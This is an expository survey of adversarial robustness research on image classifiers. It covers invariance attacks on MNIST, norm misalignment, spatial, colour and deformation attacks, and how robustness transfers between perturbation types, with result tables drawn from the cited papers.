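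To attack trained networks, both teams looked for small changes that turn one handwritten digit into another. They searched the training set for images of other digits, allowing each candidate to rotate by up to 20 degrees, shift by up to 6 of the 28 pixels, shear by up to 20% and change size by up to 50%. They then altered the original to resemble a close match:

- The ℓ0 version of the attack limits how many pixels change, however much each one changes. The researchers grouped the differing pixels into clusters, tried every combination of clusters, and used a generative model to pick the most plausible digit. Successful attacks changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.
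- The ℓ∞ version moves each pixel towards the other digit by at most a fixed amount, 0.3 or 0.4.

Neither version uses the network under test, so success depends only on whether people see a new digit. Forty people labelled the altered images, mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones, and an attack succeeded if at least 70% agreed on a new label. Tramèr and colleagues report success for 55% of the ℓ0 images, 21% of the ℓ∞ images at radius 0.3 and 37% at radius 0.4. The 55% figure may be slightly too high, because they also report that 34 of 100 images kept their label and 18 had no consensus. That leaves 48, the count in the text of the 2019 paper. When one of the researchers altered digits by hand, the success rate was 26% at radius 0.3 and 88% at 0.4.

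On the successful images, an ordinary network agreed with the new human label in 80% of the ℓ0 cases, and a network designed for ℓ0 robustness agreed in 38%. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, the ordinary network agreed in 33% of cases, and one adversarially trained at that radius agreed in none. This comparison is less reliable because it rests on few images, and the ordinary network in the 2019 paper scored only 54% and 0% on the two kinds of attack. Tramèr and colleagues provide better evidence from networks they trained at ℓ∞ radii from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained at larger radii agreed with people less often, and even those trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one.

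A mathematical guarantee does not help if the radius is too large. One MNIST network came with a proof that at least 87% of test images keep their correct classification under every ℓ∞ change up to 0.4. The network gave the original label to 96% of the 100 automatically altered images at that radius, but matched the human label on only 63% of them. It matched the human label on 12% of the images altered by hand. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label still applies after the change.

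### Features that are too robust

Tramèr and colleagues explain that a network that ignores what defines a digit can still succeed on ordinary test images by relying on "overly robust" features, which predict the label in the dataset but not in the wider task. For example, the number of bright pixels has little to do with whether a shape is an 8, but in MNIST it predicts the digit 8 fairly well, even under ℓ∞ changes of 0.4.

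They also adapt the task of Tsipras and colleagues to include an oracle. One coordinate is +1/2 or −1/2, and its sign defines the true class. Another is +1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the class in general, but in the dataset it nearly always matches the class because data collection has removed unusual cases. Suppose it matches 99% of the time and the dataset has no labelling errors. The usefulness of the defining feature is then 1 and that of the coincidental feature is 0.98. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.6, these fall to −0.2 and 0.38, so under the definition, the coincidental feature is robust and the defining one is non-robust.

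The adversary can change the true class only at radii of 0.5 and above, but the coincidental feature already has the higher robust usefulness at 0.4 (0.58 against 0.2). Adversarial training can therefore favour the coincidental feature even when the radius is small enough to preserve every label. This may be why the MNIST networks trained at small radii also agreed less with people.

As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks on digits with small rotations and shifts, changes that should not affect how a digit is classified. These networks agreed with people more often, but those trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended network.

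### The formal trade-off

A smaller radius does not remove the problem if the norm is misaligned with the oracle. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if, for every image, all images of the same class are closer than any image of another class. Suppose this fails for an image $x$, so that the nearest image of another class, $x_2$, is closer than some image $x_1$ of the same class. Then no radius around $x$ guarantees the right answer for both $x_1$ and $x_2$. If the radius is below $\varepsilon^*(x)$, robustness at $x$ guarantees nothing about $x_1$, which the model may misclassify. If the radius is large enough to cover $x_1$, it also covers $x_2$, which a robust model must then misclassify.

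The condition for this trade-off is easy to meet, because finding an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself. With such a distance, every image could be classified correctly by its nearest example, given only one labelled example of each class. The result also does not rule out a good classifier, since a perfect copy of the oracle would make neither kind of mistake. At large radii, however, that copy would fail the usual robustness test.

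The practical effect depends on how $\varepsilon^*(x)$ compares with the radii that researchers use. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in an ImageNet photograph through an ℓ2 change of 19, about six times the radius of 3 that Ilyas and colleagues used on their version of ImageNet. Random noise with an ℓ2 size of 19 was imperceptible. The limit $\varepsilon^*(x)$ also varies within a dataset. Jacobsen and colleagues found some pairs of digits easier to turn into each other than others. Radii adapted to the data are meant to address this variation.

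### Attacked images that no longer show their class

On CIFAR-10, the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 already exceeds the limit for some images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) fitted formulas that predict a network's robustness from its size and the amount and quality of its training data. They used these formulas to train a network that reached 73.71% robust accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. This was about three points above the previous record. The formulas also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computing power and perfect synthetic training images.

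To investigate this ceiling, three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 of 10,000 test images on which the attack had fooled the network. The team counted an image as valid if two of the four labellers recognised its original class, or if one person did with high confidence. The other 727 were invalid. Some showed no clear object, but in 39% of the 727, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class.

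On those roughly 280 images, the network changed its answer just as people did, but the benchmark counts this as a failure. To be marked correct on them, a network would have to ignore a visible change of class, which is the fault that invariance-based attacks exploit. Excluding the 727 invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score 90.46% on all the attacked images, close to the ceiling in their formulas. The estimate assumes people would correctly label every image the network got right, and it relies on three labellers from the team. The attack also targeted the network, so one aimed at people could produce more invalid images.

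As of April 2026, the RobustBench leaderboard still ranked this network first. A modified version called MeanSparse has higher accuracy under AutoAttack, 75.28%, but a stronger attack lowers it to 73.10%. Bunzel found no CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench from after 2024.

### One network for many radii

A network trained at one radius usually does worse at others. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained separate CIFAR-10 networks at several ℓ∞ radii, plus a single network that takes the radius as an extra input. The table shows percentage accuracy under AutoAttack at four test radii.

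| Network | 0 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at 0 | 95.1 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Trained at 2/255 | 91.1 | 75.0 | 51.7 | 18.0 |
| Trained at 4/255 | 88.5 | 74.2 | 56.1 | 26.8 |
| Trained at 8/255 | 84.1 | 68.1 | 57.0 | 31.3 |
| Given the test radius as input | 93.9 | 73.9 | 54.7 | 25.3 |

Among the separate networks, one trained at 8/255 learns to ignore features that would have helped at 2/255, which is consistent with fewer features remaining robust as the radius grows.

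Hou and Liu suspected that networks for different radii mostly duplicate each other, so they built a single network that uses the same main weights at every radius. A small added component converts the radius into a scaling factor and an offset for each channel of the internal layers, and increases the number of parameters by 4.6%. They vary the radius at random during training. The scaling factor they report for each layer falls by at most 0.036 as the radius grows from 0 to 8/255, so a mild reweighting of shared features accounts for much of the adjustment.

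The evidence is mixed on whether this works equally well at all radii. Under projected gradient descent, the single network scored 45.2% at 8/255, slightly above the 43.1% of the network trained for that radius. Hou and Liu write that it matches or beats the specialised networks under every attack they tried, but their AutoAttack results contradict this at all but the smallest radii. With a larger architecture, the single network scored 24.5% at 8/255, against 37.5% for the specialised network. Sharing features therefore seems to reduce robustness somewhat at large radii.

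They also compared internal responses to the same unaltered images. The single network's responses change gradually as the radius input increases, whereas those of separately trained networks are far apart. But the distance between separate networks is a poor measure of the radius's effect. In the first layer measured, networks trained at 1/255 and 8/255 are equally far from the ordinary one, probably because separately trained networks can arrange similar features differently. The experiment shows that one set of features can work reasonably well at several radii, but not whether separate networks learn the same features.

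The defender must also supply the single network with the radius, which they usually do not know. Setting it to 8/255 as a precaution lowers accuracy on unaltered images from 93.9% to 87.4%.

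## Rotations, translations and other changes that norms do not measure

The definition of a robust feature does not require a norm, so the perturbation set $\Delta(x)$ can contain the differences between an image and its slightly rotated copies. People hardly notice a rotation of a few degrees, but it is a very large change in every ℓp norm. A feature that withstands ℓp attacks may therefore fail on a slightly rotated image.

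### Why a small shift is a large change in every norm

Norms compare images pixel by pixel, at fixed positions. Suppose a handwritten 1 is a straight vertical stroke, 20 pixels tall, with sharp edges. Moving it sideways by one pixel fills 20 empty pixels with ink and empties 20 others. This change measures 40 in ℓ1, 6.3 in ℓ2 and 1 in ℓ∞, whereas the radii Tramèr and Boneh use for MNIST are 10, 2 and 0.3. Rotation has a similar effect because it moves each point in proportion to its distance from the centre. A six-degree rotation moves a stroke's end by about one pixel when that end is ten pixels from the centre.

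Enlarging the ball until it includes the shift does not help, because the ball then also includes changes that turn one digit into another. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 contains every possible image. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues turned one digit into another by changing roughly 26 pixels. The size of that change is at most about 26 in ℓ1 and 5.1 in ℓ2, which is smaller in both norms than moving the 1 by a single pixel. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) argues that an ideal distance between images would stay close to zero under small shifts, unlike the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances.

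The set of small rotations and shifts is also far smaller than a norm ball. An angle and two distances describe each member, and the set includes almost no patterns of faint noise. Since neither set contains the other, one feature could be robust only to noise and another only to rotation.

### Searching all small rotations and shifts

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) tested image classifiers on rotations of up to 30° in either direction, combined with shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width and height (3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 24 on ImageNet). It tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts on each image, and counted the image as correct only if the network classified every version correctly. The table gives percentage accuracy for networks with ordinary training.

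| Dataset | Unaltered | One random change | Worst of 10 random changes | Worst of all 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3 | 94.2 | 73.3 | 26.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6 | 60.9 | 20.1 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet | 76.0 | 63.4 | 47.8 | 31.4 |

Trying ten random rotations and translations greatly reduces the network's accuracy, and an attacker can do this without knowing the network's internals. Gradient-based attacks, which work well inside norm balls, were less effective than ten random tries, leaving 62.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The network's error rises and falls many times as the angle changes, so an attack that follows the gradient gets stuck. When Engstrom and colleagues added a black border so that nothing left the frame, accuracy on CIFAR-10 still fell from 91.8% to 6.6%, so the loss of the image's corners does not explain the failures.

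Adversarial training against ℓ∞ noise gave little or no protection against rotations and translations. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under the full search only from 2.8% to 6.0%. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 26.0% to 1.2%, mainly because the network became much more sensitive to translations. Under translations alone, the ordinary network kept 89.8% accuracy and the ℓ∞-trained network 34.1%.

Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts worked much better. Together with a majority vote over several randomly rotated and shifted copies of each test image, it raised worst-case accuracy to 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

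### Hiding the strong coordinate

These accuracies describe whole networks. To show that features robust to one kind of change can be vulnerable to another, and vice versa, Tramèr and Boneh return to the artificial task with one strong coordinate and $d$ weak ones. They arrange the coordinates in a grid, like pixels. The weak coordinates are unchanged, with mean $\eta y$, but the strong coordinate is now normally distributed with mean $y$ and variance $1/\alpha^2$, where $\alpha = \eta\sqrt{d}$ stays fixed as $d$ grows.

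The weak coordinates all follow the same distribution, so rearranging them makes no statistical difference. A rotation or shift matters only because it moves the strong coordinate. Tramèr and Boneh model the transformation as a swap that puts the strong coordinate in one of $N$ positions. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give $N = 7 \times 7 = 49$.

This example compares the usefulness of two features when $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$. The first feature is whatever value is in the strong coordinate's usual position.

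| Adversary | Value in the strong position | Average of the weak positions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| ℓ∞, radius 0.06 | 0.89 | −0.95 |
| Spatial, 49 positions | −2.1 | 0.94 |

The spatial adversary can replace the strong value with the most misleading of 48 weak ones, but this barely changes an average over 10,000 positions.

A cleverer classifier might look for the strong coordinate among the $N$ positions. Tramèr and Boneh's second theorem shows that this does not help much when $N$ is large. The proof compares the inputs that the two adversaries can produce:

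1. An ℓ∞ adversary with radius 2η moves the mean of every weak coordinate from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. The strong coordinate still indicates the true class, while the weak ones look exactly as if they came from the other class.
2. A spatial adversary starts by swapping the strong coordinate into a random one of the $N$ positions. A value near 1 or −1 does not stand out among many values with a standard deviation of 1, so the result looks almost like an input with no strong coordinate. The remaining statistical difference shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{N}$.
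3. The result looks almost the same whichever sign the strong coordinate had. The adversary can therefore reverse the process as if the sign had been the opposite one, by picking a weak coordinate with a suitable value and moving it into the strong position. The input now seems to have a strong coordinate from the wrong class and weak ones from the right class.
4. An input from class +1 after the ℓ∞ attack is now almost indistinguishable from an input from class −1 after the spatial attack. Whatever a classifier answers will be right for one and wrong for the other.

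If $R_\infty$ and $R_{\text{spatial}}$ are a classifier's error rates under the two attacks, then for every classifier

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(R_\infty + R_{\text{spatial}}\right) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} - O\!\left(1/\sqrt{N}\right).$$

For $N = 49$, $\alpha = 2$ and at least 200 weak coordinates, Tramèr and Boneh estimate numerically that any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5% across the two perturbation types. Guessing gives 50%, so the two types are nearly mutually exclusive. Two separate classifiers, one for each attack, can each keep their error below 10%.

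The theorem depends on the weak coordinates being independent and interchangeable. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are related, so an object is still recognisable after it moves, and a network can learn to find it in its new position.

### Training one network against both

The conflict is much milder in networks trained on real images. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks against ℓ∞ noise, with a radius of 0.3 on MNIST and 4/255 on CIFAR-10, and against the rotations and shifts that Engstrom and colleagues used. Networks trained against only one type failed almost completely against the other. When the adversary could choose either type for each image, the networks trained against ℓ∞ noise had 0.2% accuracy on MNIST and 8.7% on CIFAR-10, and those trained against rotations and shifts had 0% on both.

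Training on whichever attack did more damage to each image raised this union accuracy to 83.8% on MNIST and 65.7% on CIFAR-10. A single network can reach at most roughly the lower of the two specialists' scores against their own attacks, which was 91.4% on MNIST and 71.0% on CIFAR-10. Training against both types fell short of that ceiling by about five to eight percentage points, far less than in the artificial task, so some features of real images must withstand both types reasonably well.

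The CIFAR-10 networks fit their training images perfectly, and Tramèr and Boneh suggest that they may have memorised more of them because they could not learn enough features robust to both attacks. Rotating or shifting an image also leaves black areas at its edges, which a system could use to detect a spatial attack and pass the image to the spatially trained network. Such a system would match the specialists' average score against the two attacks, which the jointly trained network did not.

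### Why mixing noise with rotation helps the attacker

An adversary can also use both types on the same image. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker spend a fraction β of the spatial budget and the remaining 1 − β of the noise budget. With β = 1/2, for example, the attacker can rotate the image by up to 15°, shift it by up to 1.5 pixels, and add noise up to half the usual radius. Combining the two types cut the accuracy of the jointly trained networks from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise had a smaller effect on a CIFAR-10 network trained on those two types, reducing its accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%.

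For a linear classifier, a mixture of two ℓp attacks is no stronger than the better of the two alone, because halving an attack's radius halves how much it can lower the classifier's score. If the full ℓ∞ attack lowers the score by 10 and the full ℓ1 attack lowers it by 8, an even split lowers it by at most 9. Neural networks are often close to linear near the data, which would explain why the mixture was only slightly stronger in practice.

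The damage from a spatial attack is not proportional to its budget. A larger budget gives the attacker more positions, but the attacker needs only one harmful position, which may be right next to the original. Tramèr and Boneh construct such a case in their proof for linear classifiers that give the strong coordinate the largest weight and all others a positive weight. Suppose the score for the correct class is 1.1, and the worst swap and the full ℓ∞ attack would each lower it by 1, so neither succeeds alone. If the worst swap is with the nearest position, it uses only 2/49 of the spatial budget and leaves 96% of the noise budget. The swap and the remaining noise together lower the score by 1.96, to −0.86, and the classifier fails.

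Engstrom and colleagues gave their attacker the full budget for both types and found that the losses in accuracy roughly added up.

### Random rotations

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, studied rotations of up to 180° chosen at random, which are closer to what a camera might produce than worst-case rotations. They report a gradual trade-off. Networks trained on wider ranges of rotation became less robust to ℓ∞ noise, and networks trained at larger ℓ∞ radii changed their predictions more often when an image was rotated.

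This last measure is hard to interpret at large angles, because a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, and the measure counts the answer 9 as an error. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 avoids that problem. The table gives this accuracy as a percentage, with rotations drawn at random from the full range and an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

| Training | Unaltered | ℓ∞ attack | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9 | 0.1 | 34.0 |
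| Random rotations | 85.0 | 0.0 | 83.8 |
| ℓ∞ attacks | 80.1 | 44.9 | 33.1 |
| Both at once | 54.6 | 32.8 | 53.7 |
| Both, with increasing difficulty | 66.6 | 37.2 | 63.0 |

Training against ℓ∞ attacks hardly affected accuracy on rotated images, which was already low. The conflict appears when one network has to handle both rotations and ℓ∞ attacks. Training for one and then the other did not help, because the network lost most of its gains from the first stage. The last row shows a network that Kamath and colleagues trained first on rotations and then on both together, while gradually widening the rotations and increasing the ℓ∞ radius. It beat the network trained on both at once in every column, so part of the apparent trade-off came from the training method.

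Their theorem gives weaker support than their experiments. They use a version of the strong-and-weak task in which the strong coordinate is the centre pixel, which rotation leaves in place. If it matches the label with probability $p$, they prove that

$$\text{accuracy under rotation} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\big(1 - \text{accuracy under ℓ∞ attack}\big).$$

A classifier that uses only the centre pixel has accuracy $p$ under both attacks, so both accuracies can be high, for example when $p = 0.95$. Kamath and colleagues conclude that they cannot, but the bound forces a serious conflict only when the strong coordinate is unreliable.

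Another approach is to build the invariance into the network. Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, found that networks whose internal responses rotate along with the image are much less vulnerable to geometric attacks. But invariance can reduce robustness under other threat models. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, showed that a linear classifier unaffected by circular shifts, in which pixels leaving one edge re-enter at the other, can separate classes only by their average brightness. Such a classifier must give every pixel the same weight, which makes it as vulnerable as possible to ℓ∞ noise.

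### Colour shifts and smooth deformations

Changes of colour affect other features. A blue background may help to identify aeroplanes, and an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 leaves a blue sky blue, but a change of hue can turn it orange. In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) shifted the hue and saturation of all pixels in an image by the same amounts and kept a standard measure of brightness fixed. With up to 1,000 random tries per image, they cut accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7% for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and from 87.3% to 8.4% for an ℓ∞-trained one. They assume that people recognise objects mainly by shape, and therefore that no change of hue alters the class.

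Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, instead moved each pixel by its own small distance. Their attack penalises differences between the movements of neighbouring pixels, so the picture bends smoothly. It fooled ordinary networks on more than 98% of CIFAR-10 images. The penalty sets no fixed limit on these differences, so the attack as they define it has no radius within which a feature could be called robust.

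Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, compared deformations of this kind with ℓ∞ noise and a milder colour attack. The colour attack applies one smooth function to every pixel's colour, so pixels that start the same colour end the same colour. It also limits how far any colour can move. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Trained against | Colour attack | ℓ∞ attack, 8/255 | Deformation |
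|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Colour attack | 45.8 | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| ℓ∞ attack | 50.6 | 30.6 | 16.0 |
| Deformation | 8.0 | 0.5 | 26.2 |

The ℓ∞-trained network resisted this colour attack even better than the network trained against it, but Hosseini and Poovendran's unrestricted hue shifts defeated an ℓ∞-trained network.

*Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019) proposes applying several types of small change in sequence to approximate the full set of changes that people do not notice. Later work on perceptual distances tries to capture that set with a single measure. A sequence can produce images that no single type of change allows. Laidlaw and Feizi give the example of darkening a whole image slightly and then brightening one pixel. Their network kept only 3.6% accuracy against an attack that combined colour changes, deformation and ℓ∞ noise,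 even though they had trained it against that combination.

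## How far robustness to one perturbation carries over to others

In a transfer test, researchers train a network against one type of perturbation and attack it with another. Using the same network avoids comparing networks that may have learned different features. In a two-class task, the network's output score is itself a feature, because it is a function from inputs to real numbers, so the test shows whether that feature is robust to both types of perturbation. Accuracy measures the feature's robust usefulness only approximately, because it depends only on the sign of the score, while robust usefulness averages the score's value.

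### What geometry guarantees

Robustness within an ℓ∞ ball guarantees robustness within the ℓ2 ball of the same radius, because the ℓ∞ ball contains the ℓ2 ball. But the usual ℓ2 radius on CIFAR-10 is about 16 times the usual ℓ∞ radius, so this guarantee covers very few of the perturbations available to an ℓ2 adversary.

Guarantees in two norms together go a little further. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, considered a classifier that withstands every change inside an ℓ1 ball of radius $\varepsilon_1$ and an ℓ∞ ball of radius $\varepsilon_\infty$, where neither ball contains the other. The largest ℓ2 ball that fits inside the two has radius

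$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_\infty^2 + \frac{(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_\infty)^2}{d-1}} .$$

For CIFAR-10, with $\varepsilon_1 = 2$ and $\varepsilon_\infty = 2/255$, a perturbation outside both the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls can have an ℓ2 length as small as 0.037. An adversary can leave both balls by changing one value by slightly more than 2/255 and spreading the rest of the ℓ1 budget over the other 3,071 values, which adds very little ℓ2 length.

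The guarantee is better for a linear classifier. Its decision boundary is flat, so if the boundary misses both balls, it also misses every line segment between them. The ℓ2 radius is then about $\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_\infty}$, or 0.125 here, however many pixels the image has. Many neural networks are exactly linear within a small region around each image. Croce and Hein enlarged these regions during training and obtained the first networks with useful guarantees in every norm from ℓ1 to ℓ∞.

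### Certified and adversarially trained networks

A certificate is a proof that no allowed change to a given image alters the network's answer. Croce and Hein examined networks trained with other methods to have certificates under ℓ∞ alone. One MNIST network had certificates for 95.6% of test images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, but for none at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3. For all the ℓ∞-certified networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, the upper bound on ℓ2 error was above 99%.

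These bounds do not show that the networks are fragile under ℓ2. Under actual ℓ2 attacks, the MNIST network's error was 2.8%, compared with 3.1% for an ordinary network, so the radius was too small to test transfer. The verification tools were also weaker for ℓ2 than for ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10, the upper bounds on ℓ2 error were lower, at 66% to 85%.

The attack results on CIFAR-10 and a dataset of German traffic signs are more informative. The table gives percentage accuracy under attack at ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ radii of 2, 0.1 and 2/255 for CIFAR-10, and 3, 0.2 and 4/255 for traffic signs.

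| Dataset and training | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 39.0 | 51.1 | 11.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 attacks | 58.1 | 64.7 | 37.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ attacks | 60.4 | 66.7 | 47.5 |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 39.5 | 61.6 | 28.9 |
| Traffic signs, ℓ2 attacks | 56.0 | 72.8 | 41.1 |
| Traffic signs, ℓ∞ attacks | 36.0 | 75.1 | 68.3 |
| Traffic signs, ℓ∞ certificates | 12.2 | 58.9 | 63.9 |

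On CIFAR-10, training against ℓ∞ attacks improved robustness under all three norms (ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞), and it gave more ℓ2 robustness than ℓ2 training did. This contradicts a remark in Croce and Hein's introduction that such networks are no more robust than normal ones under other norms. On traffic signs, the network trained for ℓ∞ certificates was far more robust than the ordinary one under ℓ∞, and the gain carried over to ℓ2, but it was far less robust under ℓ1. Its lower accuracy on unaltered signs, 84.4% against 93.2%, explains only a small part of its lower ℓ1 robustness.

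Robustness also failed to transfer on MNIST. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, tested a network by Madry and colleagues that was then the strongest defence for this dataset. It kept 88.79% accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, but it was no more robust than an undefended network to ℓ2 changes or to changes in a few pixels. Rounding every pixel to black or white gives almost as much ℓ∞ robustness, but an adversary who can change a few pixels a lot can push them across the midpoint.

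Schott and colleagues proposed a classifier that fits a separate generative model to each digit and picks the digit whose model best explains the image. They report the best results at the time under ℓ2, ℓ∞ and a limit on the number of changed pixels. Under ℓ∞, the ranking depends on the radius. Madry and colleagues' network did better at 0.3, but a version of the new classifier that also rounds pixels did better at 0.35.

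### Transfer on larger photographs

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes against five types of attack, each at several sizes. The attacks were perturbations bounded by each of the three norms, elastic deformations (which bend the image smoothly), and changes to the frequency coefficients stored in JPEG files. Training against strong elastic deformations generally raised accuracy against them but lowered it against every other attack.

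In the other direction, training against the other attacks protected networks from weak deformations. When Kang and colleagues deliberately left weak deformations out of the comparison, this protection seemed to disappear. A transfer test at a single perturbation size can therefore miss transfer that occurs at other sizes.

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, the same team added attacks that use artificial fog, snow and a pattern called Gabor noise. They scored each network against an attack by adding up its accuracy at six attack sizes and dividing by the total of the best accuracies that training against that attack could achieve. A score of 100 means the network is as robust as networks trained against that attack. The last column averages the scores for ℓ1, deformation, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor attacks, none of which these networks had trained against.

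| Training | Unaltered accuracy (%) | ℓ∞ score | ℓ2 score | Six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, up to 4/255 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, up to 16/255 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| ℓ2, up to 9.4 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

Training against moderate ℓ∞ attacks tripled the score on the unfamiliar attacks. Raising the radius from 4/255 to 16/255 improved the ℓ∞ score but lowered the scores on the other attacks, a decline that a researcher who tested only ℓ∞ would have missed. Training against ℓ2 attacks transferred best and helped substantially against every attack except fog.

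Models can also gain some protection against unfamiliar attacks without adversarial training. AugMix, which randomly mixes simple changes to the training images, raised the average score on the six attacks from 13.2 to 23.2, but the ℓ∞ score only from 2.7 to 6.1.

### The worst of many attacks

Average scores can hide complete failures. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. The types cover the three norms, colour shifts, two kinds of deformation, two JPEG attacks and changes within a perceptual distance. As in the ImageNet tests, each score compares a network with specialists trained against that attack, but here each strength has its own score.

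The best average score over all the attacks was 67.76. The best score on a network's own worst attack was 3.30, so even this network classified at most 3.3% of images correctly under some attack, where guessing would give 10%. Some of the strongest attacks may change what the picture shows, because the ℓ∞ radius goes up to 0.1, about three times the 8/255 at which Bartoldson and colleagues found images that no longer showed their class. The scoring partly corrects for this, since a specialist also does badly on such images.

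A network trained against all three norms had the highest average score. But a network trained only on ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5, with a million extra synthetic images, came second with 65.44, so much of its robustness must have transferred. Deformations were the hardest attacks to resist. The best average score against elastic deformations was 38.48, from a network trained only against ℓ∞ noise.

In separate experiments, extra training data raised the average score but not the worst one. Longer training raised the average and lowered the worst, mainly because of elastic deformations. Larger networks often did worse than smaller ones, although they tend to do better against the attack they trained on.

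Purification, a more recent defence, uses a generative model to remove perturbations before classification. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) reports that purification works well against unseen types of attack, whereas adversarial training works better against new attacks within one threat model. But a purifier trained on CIFAR-10 loses much of its accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has different classes. Hou and Liu found that the internal responses of adversarially trained networks form clear clusters for each class at the training radius, but that these clusters break up as the attack radius moves away from it. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) includes ℓ1 attacks, ℓ2 attacks and common corruptions in its standard evaluation of networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks.

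### Comparison with a nearest-neighbour classifier

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each image the label of the closest training image, without any adversarial training. Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, showed that if the nearest training image of the right class is closer than the nearest one of the wrong class by more than δ in ℓ2, no alteration smaller than δ/2 can change the classifier's answer. Such an alteration increases the first distance by less than δ/2 and reduces the second by less than δ/2. They extend this guarantee to ℓ∞ through the relation between the norms, which weakens it by the same factor of $\sqrt{d}$ as before.

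They compared this nearest-neighbour classifier with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between a network's outputs on original and altered images. Each of the 45 tasks was to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart. The researchers trained TRADES on ℓ∞ attacks with a radius of 8/255 and tuned it separately for each task. TRADES averaged 73% accuracy under those attacks but 28% under ℓ2 attacks with a radius of 1.74. The nearest-neighbour classifier averaged 59% and 53% respectively, and it also beat almost all of 69 ℓ∞-trained networks from RobustBench under the ℓ2 attack.

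The ℓ2 perturbations differ from those in training by more than Hagai and Weiss suggest when they call them "only slightly different". A change of 8/255 to every value has an ℓ2 size of 1.74, so the ℓ2 ball of that radius contains the whole ℓ∞ ball and much more. The radius is also about 3.5 times the usual one for ℓ2. Some loss of accuracy was therefore unavoidable, although the nearest-neighbour result shows that it need not be so large. The nearest-neighbour classifier is less accurate on unaltered images, however, at 75% against 93% for TRADES.

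Their MNIST results are less reliable. They used an ℓ2 radius of 8.4, but a perturbation of about 5.1 can already turn one digit into another. The nearest-neighbour classifier also scored higher under ℓ2 (85%) than under ℓ∞ (79%). This is impossible for exact results on the same images, because the ℓ2 ball contains the ℓ∞ ball.

### Features that vary little

*Position* (2024) notes that researchers have little understanding of which other attacks a given defence will resist. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, offer a partial answer. Let $S(x)$ be the set of altered versions of $x$ used in training, and let $T(x)$ be a larger set that contains it. The network first computes a list of features $h(x)$ and then classifies the image from them. The variation of the features over $T$ is

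$$V(h,T) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2 \in T(x)} \|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2\Big].$$

Suppose that moving the features by some distance can change the network's output by at most σ times that distance, and that the loss changes by at most ρ times as much as the output. The unaltered image belongs to both sets, so replacing it with the worst image in $T(x)$ adds at most ρσ times the distance the features move. If $L_S$ and $L_T$ are the average worst-case losses over the two sets, then

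$$L_T \le L_S + \rho\sigma\, V(h,T).$$

Small variation is not enough on its own, since constant features have none but make $L_S$ large.

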